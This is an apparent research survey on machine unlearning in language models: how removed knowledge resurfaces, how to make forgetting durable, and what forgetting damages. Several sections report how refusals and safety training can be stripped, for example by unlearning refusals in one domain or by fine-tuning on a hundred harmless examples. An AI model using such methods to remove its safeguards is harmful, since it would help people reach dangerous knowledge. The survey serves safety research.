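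Sometimes a model still gives the supposedly forgotten answer in different words. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, used NPO to make a small Llama model forget facts about TOFU's invented authors. When asked which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa usually writes in, the model originally answered that she "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". After unlearning, it replied, "She mainly writes in English." The probability of the original answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, and the reply's overlap with the original wording had fallen from 1.00 to 0.20, so by these measures the model had mostly forgotten.

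Li and colleagues call the cause the squeezing effect. When unlearning makes the target reply less likely, the lost probability has to go to other replies, and it tends to go to ones that were already likely, which are often paraphrases of the target. Suppose the exact answer has a probability of 0.60, a paraphrase has 0.30, and replies that don't reveal the fact have 0.10 in total. If unlearning cuts the exact answer to 0.06 and the others grow in proportion, the paraphrase rises to about 0.71. The probability that the model reveals the fact then falls only from 0.90 to about 0.77.

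Gradient ascent failed differently on another question, where the model repeated the word "always". This reply scored zero, the best possible result, on all three standard measures.

Li and colleagues' remedy is to penalise the model's current most likely replies as well as the original answer. One version does this for individual tokens, and another has the model write complete replies and adds them to the forget set. They report that the approach balances forgetting and retention better than existing methods on three benchmarks. However, it still works by lowering the probability of outputs, and the Korean experiment showed that a model can produce the intended outputs while its weights still hold the knowledge.

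### Harmless training that revives old answers

Forgotten material can return even when the new training data do not contain it. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that this depends more on whether the new sentences resemble the forgotten ones in form than on whether they share a topic, which earlier researchers had thought was the main cause. They made a model forget ten authors from the TOFU dataset, trained copies of it on one of two harmless datasets, and tested whether the copies could again give those authors' full names. The first dataset contained other facts about the same authors, such as their birthplaces. The second asked for the full names of different authors, in much the same words as the forgotten questions.

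The second set consistently revived more names. In one comparison after gradient ascent, the first set revived none even after many steps, while the second needed only a few updates to revive names. SCRUB suppressed the names sooner than gradient ascent or NPO, but the similar questions could bring all of them back. Yoon and colleagues also re-examined the earlier evidence that topic mattered, and found that the sets of related text had often been larger, which gave the model more training. With equal training, the advantage of related text largely disappeared.

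Their remedy is to paraphrase the forget set in many ways before unlearning. This reduced the recovery, sped up forgetting and did less damage to the rest of the model. Paraphrasing takes few resources, but it may help less with ordinary text because TOFU's questions are unusually repetitive.

Similar wording cannot be the only reason forgotten behaviour comes back. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports that in small networks trained on logical rules, an erased rule could return after training on unrelated ones. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests that unlearning may make a model less likely to use its old knowledge without altering that knowledge, so later training can make the model more likely to use it again. This theory covers facts learned in fine-tuning and does not extend to pretraining.

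### Copying the model into a fresh network

In the Korean experiment, the network that started from random weights never acquired the hidden knowledge. Lee and colleagues based a remedy on this, using distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". The developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method to the teacher, then trains a new network as the student on outputs that no longer show the unwanted skill. In the language and arithmetic experiments, the students relearned the forgotten skills much more slowly than their teachers, and sometimes almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

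Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

new weight = (1 − α) × unlearned weight + α × β × random weight

This resembles Shrink and Perturb, the partial reset that improved some image classifiers. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its value, plus a little noise. A higher α makes the forgetting more durable but the repair longer. The strongest setting matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the compute needed for retraining and labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

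The results were weaker for Gemma-2-2B, a model with ordinary pretraining. The treatment made it slower to relearn material from WMDP, a multiple-choice proxy for knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, but lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 4.88%. Other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to too little repair, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. That is plausible, but repairing a large model properly would take far more compute.

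Distillation also depends on how well the teacher has forgotten. On arithmetic, a teacher unlearned with RMU was worse than one unlearned with the best alternative, because it had lost more of the wanted skills and kept more of the unwanted ones. Its students were also less resistant to relearning. If a teacher still reveals a secret in paraphrase, distillation would presumably pass it on, because the student learns whatever the teacher still outputs.

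### Forgetting in layers

Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, suspect that ordinary unlearning creates one mechanism that suppresses the whole forget set. Retraining on any part of the set then switches it off for everything. Their method tries to create several separate mechanisms. It divides the forget set into parts, say A, B and C, and works in stages:

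1. Forget A while retaining B and C.
2. Forget A and B while retaining C.
3. Forget all three.

The first stage must suppress A without affecting B or C, so its mechanism should survive if the model later relearns C. Qian and colleagues tested this on WMDP with a 7-billion-parameter model. Lower accuracy means better forgetting, and guessing would score about 25%.

| Retrained on | Tested on | Accuracy after RMU | Accuracy after layered RMU |
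|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | 43% | 26% |
| B | A | 41% | 31% |
| C | B | 39% | 34% |
| A | B | 41% | 40% |
| A | C | 45% | 50% |
| B | C | 46% | 50% |

The protection worked in only one direction. Relearning C restored almost nothing of A, but relearning A restored C at least as well as before. A layered version of a method related to NPO gave more even protection, lowering accuracy by about ten points both on C after relearning A and on A after relearning C. Protection was weaker when retraining used ordinary text instead of questions. In the best case in the table, accuracy then reached 36%, compared with 50% without layers.

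Each stage takes extra compute and careful tuning. The model must also keep every pair of parts distinct, which means three pairs for three parts but 45 for ten. A developer has little control over which part later training will resemble, so one-way protection has limited use.

### Leaving material out of pretraining

A model cannot recover what it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text related to biological weapons. They used a list of keywords to flag documents. The stricter version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the other version, a small language model reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% of the training compute, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated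 abilities.

Filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the filtered-out material, whereas safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues also compared filtering with circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal activity on harmful text, and found a large difference only in the tests with further training. Before that training, circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better when the model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives.

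Filtering happens before training, so it cannot correct a fault that developers discover later. A filtered model can also still use dangerous information that someone supplies in its context. Circuit breaking reduced that ability, so the two methods complement each other, although no combination withstood every test.

Filtering training data appears to work less well for tendencies than for knowledge. When other researchers removed toxic text, the resulting models were not consistently harder to turn toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn precise scientific facts from a small number of documents, but can be rude or compliant without precise knowledge. If so, filtering will do little to prevent bad goals and dispositions.

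### Changing what the forget set does not share

Work from 2026 suggests that unlearning after training can last longer than the early results implied. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) argue that most methods change the wrong part of the model. They separated a model's internal activity on text about biological hazards into components. The largest components responded to common words and broad terms such as "virus", which also occur in harmless text, while smaller ones responded to specific technical details. Existing methods made 33–41% of their changes within the 50 largest components. Retraining made 34% of its changes there too, so it could easily undo the unlearning.

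RepSelect weakens the largest components of each update before applying it. If λ is the size of a component and λ_min is the size of the smallest of the 512 it adjusts, the method multiplies that component by

λ_min / λ

A component ten times larger than the smallest shrinks to a tenth of its size, so more of the change affects details specific to the forget set. Merullo and colleagues' curvature edit for memorised text relies on a similar distinction.

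Sondej and colleagues tested three models on hazardous biology, cyberattacks, facts about real people, abusive answers about animals, and sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them). They retrained the models on similar examples and measured how far the probability of the unwanted answers stayed below its original level. The reduction with their method was 4 to 40 times larger than with the best of five others, including NPO and RMU. MMLU scores stayed within 1–2% of the original.

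For Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of the hazardous biology answers was 1.7% after unlearning and only 3.3% after retraining. The effect on abusive answers was much smaller, a reduction in probability of about 13% per token. Sondej and colleagues point out that this reduction compounds, so a 50-token answer would become about a thousand times less likely (0.87⁵⁰ ≈ 0.001). But that calculation applies to one particular answer. Because of the squeezing effect, a model could become far less likely to produce a given insult and remain almost as likely as before to produce some other insult.

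The researchers also found that longer unlearning improved results before retraining but worsened them afterwards. A developer who continues unlearning until the model passes an output test may therefore make the forgetting less durable.

*Spectral Unlearning* (November 2026) adjusts each weight matrix as a whole instead of each weight separately. Its version of NPO stayed close to a model trained only on the retain set throughout a relearning test that used a tenth of the forget set. On a TOFU task with a small forget set, an AI judge gave *BLADE* (2026) 0.970 out of 1 for forgetting and retention, and the next best method 0.828. Both then did worse in a relearning test, but that test retrained them on the forget set itself, so some of the recovery may have been new learning.

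### Further training after release

A company that adapts a model to its own documents may unintentionally restore dangerous knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge. A model could therefore pass its safety tests and become dangerous again after a routine update without anyone noticing. Further unlearning can also reverse earlier forgetting. *CATA* (2026) reports that when image classifiers forgot several classes one after another, later requests partly restored classes forgotten earlier.

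Developers who control a model can repeat their tests after every update. They cannot retest the copies of an open-weight model that other people download and train, so before release they would need to test how it responds to the kinds of training users are likely to do. A single measurement at the end of that training could miss a temporary recovery. Yoon and colleagues found that forgotten answers could return partway through training and then fade again, so they measured recovery at every step and reported the highest value.

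Deeb and Roger accept that making dangerous knowledge hard enough to reach may be sufficient for safety, even without removing it completely, though this is difficult to verify. A bad disposition may also remain in the weights but stay suppressed, as may have happened with PEARL.

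## Damage to other knowledge, skills and values

Even if a model never recovers the forgotten material, forgetting it may damage other useful knowledge, skills and values, because they depend on the same weights and features.

A short calculation shows how the damage spreads. Suppose a developer takes one small step of gradient ascent, of size η, on an example the model should forget. If g_f is the gradient for that example and g_o is the gradient for some other example, the loss on the other example changes by about

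η · (g_f · g_o)

If the two gradients are equally long, the change in the other loss is about the change in the forgotten example's loss multiplied by the gradients' cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A step that raises the loss on the forgotten example by 0.10 therefore raises the other loss by about 0.09 if the similarity is 0.9, and by about 0.01 if it is 0.1. A retain loss counteracts this increase, but only for what the retain set represents.

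### Refusals in unrelated domains

In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) tested whether a developer can make a model stop refusing requests in one domain without weakening its refusals in others. A developer might want this for a medical chatbot, which has to give advice that a general assistant might decline to give. They used unlearning to reduce refusals in either cybersecurity or general safety in two models with 7 billion parameters, then measured refusals in seven domains.

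Targeting cybersecurity did limited damage. Mistral's refusals of general safety requests fell from 94% to 64%, and Qwen's fell from 98% to 91%. Targeting general safety did much more damage, as the table shows. The table also includes results from an attempt to limit the damage by adding a retain set of refusals from the other domains and some harmless conversations.

| Refusals | Mistral: before → after | Mistral: with retain set | Qwen: before → after | Qwen: with retain set |
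|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety (the target) | 94.0% → 36.6% | 40.9% | 98.0% → 18.3% | 16.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0% → 10.0% | 69.5% | 93.0% → 13.0% | 55.0% |
| Bias | 96.5% → 39.5% | 56.5% | 100% → 62.0% | 70.0% |
| Toxicity | 100% → 96.5% | 94.0% | 100% → 71.0% | 83.0% |
| Medical and legal advice | 45.8% → 16.7% | 26.0% | 41.7% → 33.3% | 37.5% |
| Privacy | 28.0% → 9.5% | 18.0% | 32.0% → 25.0% | 25.0% |

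The retain set fully restored Mistral's cybersecurity refusals but recovered less than a third of what the model had lost on bias. Without the retain set, scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell by about one point or less, so a developer who checked only general knowledge would have missed these losses.

Mushtaq and colleagues overstate the spread by calling it emergent misalignment. They measured how often the models refused, and a model that refuses less has not necessarily become malicious. "Safety" is also such a broad target that some spread is unsurprising. Ordinary fine-tuning on compliant answers caused similar damage, so unlearning is not uniquely risky in this respect.

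Before the unlearning, the researchers measured how much the domains overlapped in an early layer of Mistral. Cybersecurity overlapped most with general safety, and general safety overlapped with all the other domains, which matches the pattern of damage. Developers might be able to use such measurements to decide where to look for side effects, although a match for two targets is weak evidence.

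### Too little forgetting and too much

The same problem arises with facts, where it is easier to study because researchers can write questions that are more or less closely related to the target. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that the facts to forget form a short list, while nobody can list the facts to keep, which include everything else the model knows. The forgetting also has to hold however someone asks about the target facts. A model under-forgets if a rephrased question still brings out the answer, and over-forgets if it loses related knowledge.

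The SUITE benchmark tests whether a model forgets a topic and whether it keeps its other knowledge. One of its four topics is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. A direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart, and a reverse question asks which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds. An indirect question mentions only "the disaster of January 1986". The model should fail all these questions but still know when Challenger first flew, what happened to the shuttle Columbia and how deep the Challenger Deep is.

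The researchers asked which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger". The original model correctly answered L. After training on a simpler dataset, in which the word appeared only in material to be forgotten, models trained with five of the six unlearning methods gave wrong answers or gibberish, because they had learned to react to the word itself instead of the Challenger disaster.

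Peleg and colleagues used SUITE's own training data to make a Llama model with 3 billion parameters forget all four topics, one after another. They counted a target fact as known if the model revealed it in response to any version of the question. The "closest facts" are other facts about the same subject, such as Challenger's first flight.

| Method | Target facts still known | Gibberish answers about targets | Closest facts known | All retained facts known | MMLU |
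|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95% | 0.4% | 44.0% | 53.2% | 58.0% |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 38% | 84.1% | 17.3% | 47.4% | 57.2% |
| NPO with retain loss | 29% | 25.3% | 24.0% | 43.3% | 58.2% |
| JensUn | 14% | 77.2% | 25.3% | 50.0% | 58.9% |
| JensUn++ | 3% | 0.0% | 38.7% | 51.6% | 57.8% |

MMLU scores barely changed, even where the model had lost more than half of the facts closest to those it was meant to forget. A fluent false answer can be worse than gibberish. When asked about a celebrity's personal crisis, for example, the model treated with NPO described an invented scandal instead of the true event.

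JensUn++, the researchers' own method, trains the model to say that it cannot verify the information, even after it has begun to give the right answer. On retained questions, it keeps the model's output probabilities close to their original values. The method avoids gibberish, but the fact may remain in the weights even when the model politely refuses to give it. The method did more damage to the facts closest to the forgotten ones in another model, Ministral, where accuracy on them fell from 38.7% to 29.3%.

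Better training data also helped. When the Challenger disaster was the only topic to be forgotten, the model trained with gradient ascent and a retain loss recalled 23.8% of the facts it was meant to keep when using the simpler dataset and 45.2% when using SUITE, compared with 51.1% for the original model. Much of the over-forgetting therefore came from a retain set that did not make clear the limits of what to forget.

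### Losing safety training by accident

A model can also lose good behaviour through training that isn't meant to remove anything. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data could weaken its refusals of harmful requests.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, measured how often fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals. They used five such datasets to make 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. In 84 of the versions, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points. Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers, weakened refusals in all 21 versions of the seven main models trained on it with LoRA, while medical exam questions had little effect.

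The researchers then tested whether the models had forgotten which requests were harmful. They trained simple probes on the original models' internal activity to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the probes were still at least 97.7% accurate in every version. At the last position before the answer begins, they missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusals. The models evidently still represented the harm, but the signal was weaker just before they answered.

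A probe can show that a model contains information, but not whether the model uses it. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) went further by intervening in the model. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmless examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 6.2% to 75.4%. In a version with extra safety training, the rate rose from zero to 59.6%. Copying the final layer's activity from before fine-tuning into the fine-tuned copy of this second version restored 96.9% of its original preference for refusing. Starting its replies with "I'm sorry" reduced the rate of harmful answers to 2.1%.

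Fine-tuning can cut off a model's access to its safety training without erasing it, just as attempts at unlearning often only cut off access to the knowledge developers want to remove. Because the safety training is still there, a few examples can restore the safe behaviour. Guo and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, which was enough to switch off behaviour that was never very secure, ten safety examples brought harmful answers back to zero. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

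Two ways of preventing the loss worked only partly. In 2025, Zihan Guan and colleagues linked the damage to unusual examples within harmless datasets, so filtering those examples out might help. But when Guo and colleagues trained a model on the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety training, more than half of its answers to harmful requests were still harmful. With LoRA, which restricts how the weights can change, the rate of harmful answers was 2.4% after training on 100 examples but 44.8% after 5,000.

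Unlearning carries a similar risk. A retain loss usually trains the model on ordinary, harmless text, much as these experiments did. If the retain set contains no refusals, unlearning something unrelated to safety, such as an outdated fact, might weaken the model's refusals. This is an inference, but a developer can easily check it by testing refusals before and after unlearning.

### Forgetting again and again

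A developer who uses forgetting as routine maintenance would repeat it many times, and small losses add up. If each round destroyed 1% of a model's remaining useful knowledge, 25 rounds would leave 0.99²⁵, or about 78%. The developer might never notice the total loss if they compared each version only with the previous one.

In practice, the losses can grow faster than that. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) compared unlearning tasks done in sequence with the same tasks done separately, each starting from the original model. For about the same amount of forgetting, the sequence did more damage, and the damage increased with each task. One reason is that requests often concern similar material. The first request partly removes what the second targets, so applying unlearning at the same strength again is excessive.

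*FIT to Forget* (2026) found that one unlearning request had little effect on what a model retained, but 25 in a row caused a rapid decline. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) found the same problem in image generators, which lose the ability to draw unrelated things as developers remove one concept after another. Going back to the original model and removing all the concepts together did less harm, but this takes more work with every request. Handling requests in batches would be a compromise, though people would have to wait for their data to be removed.

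Some newer methods reduce the damage. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), a standard method lowered a model's score for retained knowledge by 37.1% over four forgetting requests. With an added term that keeps the model's representations of forgotten and retained material apart, the score fell by 3.0%. But forgetting became weaker with each request. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) reports that limiting how much each update can disturb earlier ones preserves more of the model's abilities without weakening the forgetting. JensUn++ reduced retained knowledge by only one to three points over its four topics.

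These experiments measured knowledge and general ability, so it is unclear whether repeated forgetting also wears down refusals. The fine-tuning results make this likely enough to test for. The obvious precaution is rehearsal, which means including refusals from many domains in the retain set in every round of forgetting. The experiment on Mistral and Qwen suggests that rehearsal helps but may not be enough. However, that was a hard case because the researchers were reducing some refusals while trying to protect others.

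### Moving bias from one group to another

Developers also have to choose what to remove, and correcting one fault can make another worse. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three language models to show less gender bias, then tested them on nine characteristics, including age, religion and disability. In one question, parents are choosing between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the model has to say which one is the good teacher. With no further information, the right answer is that nobody can tell. Other questions give enough information to choose.

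Averaged over both types of question, the models improved on most characteristics. But when the information was missing, all three got significantly worse on questions about physical appearance, and performance also declined on sexual orientation and disability.

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, ran 160 experiments with four ways of reducing bias in ten models. Each targeted bias about race, religion, gender or profession. The researchers' main score combines a model's ability to recognise a sensible sentence, L, with the percentage of cases in which it prefers a stereotype to its opposite, S:

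score = L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

An unbiased model has an S of 50. S improved significantly on the targeted bias in only 20.6% of experiments and worsened significantly in 31.5% of checks on other biases.

The score can fall because a model has lost language ability, even if its bias has decreased. A model with an L of 90 and an S of 60 scores 72. If a treatment removes the bias completely but lowers L to 70, the score falls to 70. Some of the reported harm may therefore be a loss of language ability. Chand and colleagues attribute the spread to overlapping concepts, since text about religion often also discusses gender roles, ethnicity and work.

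Neither study used unlearning in the strict sense. Paraschou and colleagues trained on preferred and rejected answers, and Chand and colleagues edited weights, adjusted internal activity or changed the prompt. But unlearning changes the same shared features. Developers who use it to remove a bias should therefore report results for each group separately, including groups they were not trying to help.

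### Misuse and blind spots

The experiments on refusals also show that tools for forgetting can remove safeguards. The same procedure can make a medical chatbot more useful or a general model more dangerous, depending on who uses it. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can apply the procedure without the developer's consent.

People could also misuse forgetting to control what others learn. In *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025) ask how to stop powerful actors from causing "digital amnesia" for political or commercial reasons. A government might want models to forget a massacre, or a company might want them to forget a product recall. Users would find more effective forgetting harder to notice. Publishing a record of what developers remove would help, but listing private information could draw attention to it.

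Removing knowledge to make a model safer can also weaken its defences. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws may fail to recognise or avoid them, much as a model with no concept of deceit would be easy to fool. They also suggest that a model might reconstruct a dangerous ability from the harmless knowledge it keeps. Their paper is mostly argument, so it does not establish how often either problem occurs.

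### False assurance

A developer who believes that a model has forgotten something dangerous may drop other precautions, so a misleading test can be worse than none. Peleg and colleagues found that, after unlearning on the simpler dataset, a model treated with RMU revealed only 4% of the Challenger facts when asked directly, but all of them when reverse and indirect questions were included. For NPO, the figure rose from 16% to 96%.

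Xu and colleagues propose a stricter standard. A developer first lists every way the information could come out or affect the system's actions, the kinds of access an attacker might have, and the times at which to test. The system passes only if the information's remaining influence is below a set limit for every combination of these, and the system has kept enough of its abilities without changing too much in other ways. If any test is missing, the claim that the system has forgotten the information is unsupported.

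This matters most for agents, which may hold the same fact in several places. A hospital's assistant might no longer have a patient's diagnosis in its weights but still have it in a stored summary or a search index. The standard is demanding, and a developer can never be certain that the list of routes is complete. But the standard at least makes clear what the developer has checked.

### What developers owe the people affected

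Even a thorough test may measure something other than what people want. Aslam and colleagues distinguish three outcomes that developers all call forgetting. In the strongest, the model never learned the information, or developers retrained the model from scratch without it. In the second, developers removed the information imperfectly, as most unlearning methods do. In the weakest, a filter or safety training only suppresses the information.

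In one hypothetical case, anonymous posts falsely accused a man called Dorian of fraud. The posts have since disappeared from the web, but a language model trained on them repeats the accusation whenever someone mentions his name. Dorian wants the association between his name and fraud permanently removed. An approximate unlearning method may leave traces that a determined user can recover, and a filter would leave the whole accusation in the model.

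Aslam and colleagues draw on the philosopher Rima Basu, who argues that forgetting can be a moral duty when remembering would unfairly fix a person's identity. Expunging a juvenile's criminal record follows the same principle. Nobody can demand that a friend completely erase an embarrassing memory, because people can't. But developers can retrain a model, so people may be entitled to ask more of developers than of a friend.

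Developers usually reply that retraining costs too much. Aslam and colleagues counter with the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its developer, Stability AI, removed explicit images from the training data and retrained the model for version 2.0, but did not remove the work of artists who had objected to its use. The company could evidently retrain when it wanted to. But retraining once for a new release is much cheaper than retraining for every request, so the example doesn't show that retraining is always reasonable. Retraining also did nothing about copies of the older version already in circulation.

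Aslam and colleagues reject another reply, that the real problem is weak filters and a perfect filter would be enough. They compare the model to a state that secretly records where its citizens go. Even a guarantee that nobody will ever use the records would not satisfy the citizens, because the state should not have them in the first place.

The comparison is persuasive for private information that a company took without consent. It is less persuasive for dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, because people mainly need the model not to help anyone use it. A filter could meet that need if developers could show that it was reliable. Removing one person's data can also harm similar people by making the model less accurate for them.

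Aslam and colleagues therefore do not demand retraining in every case, but they want developers to state which of the three outcomes they aim for and to justify anything weaker than the first. They also want regulators to specify which outcome each kind of request requires, with stricter rules for sensitive personal data than for public information.
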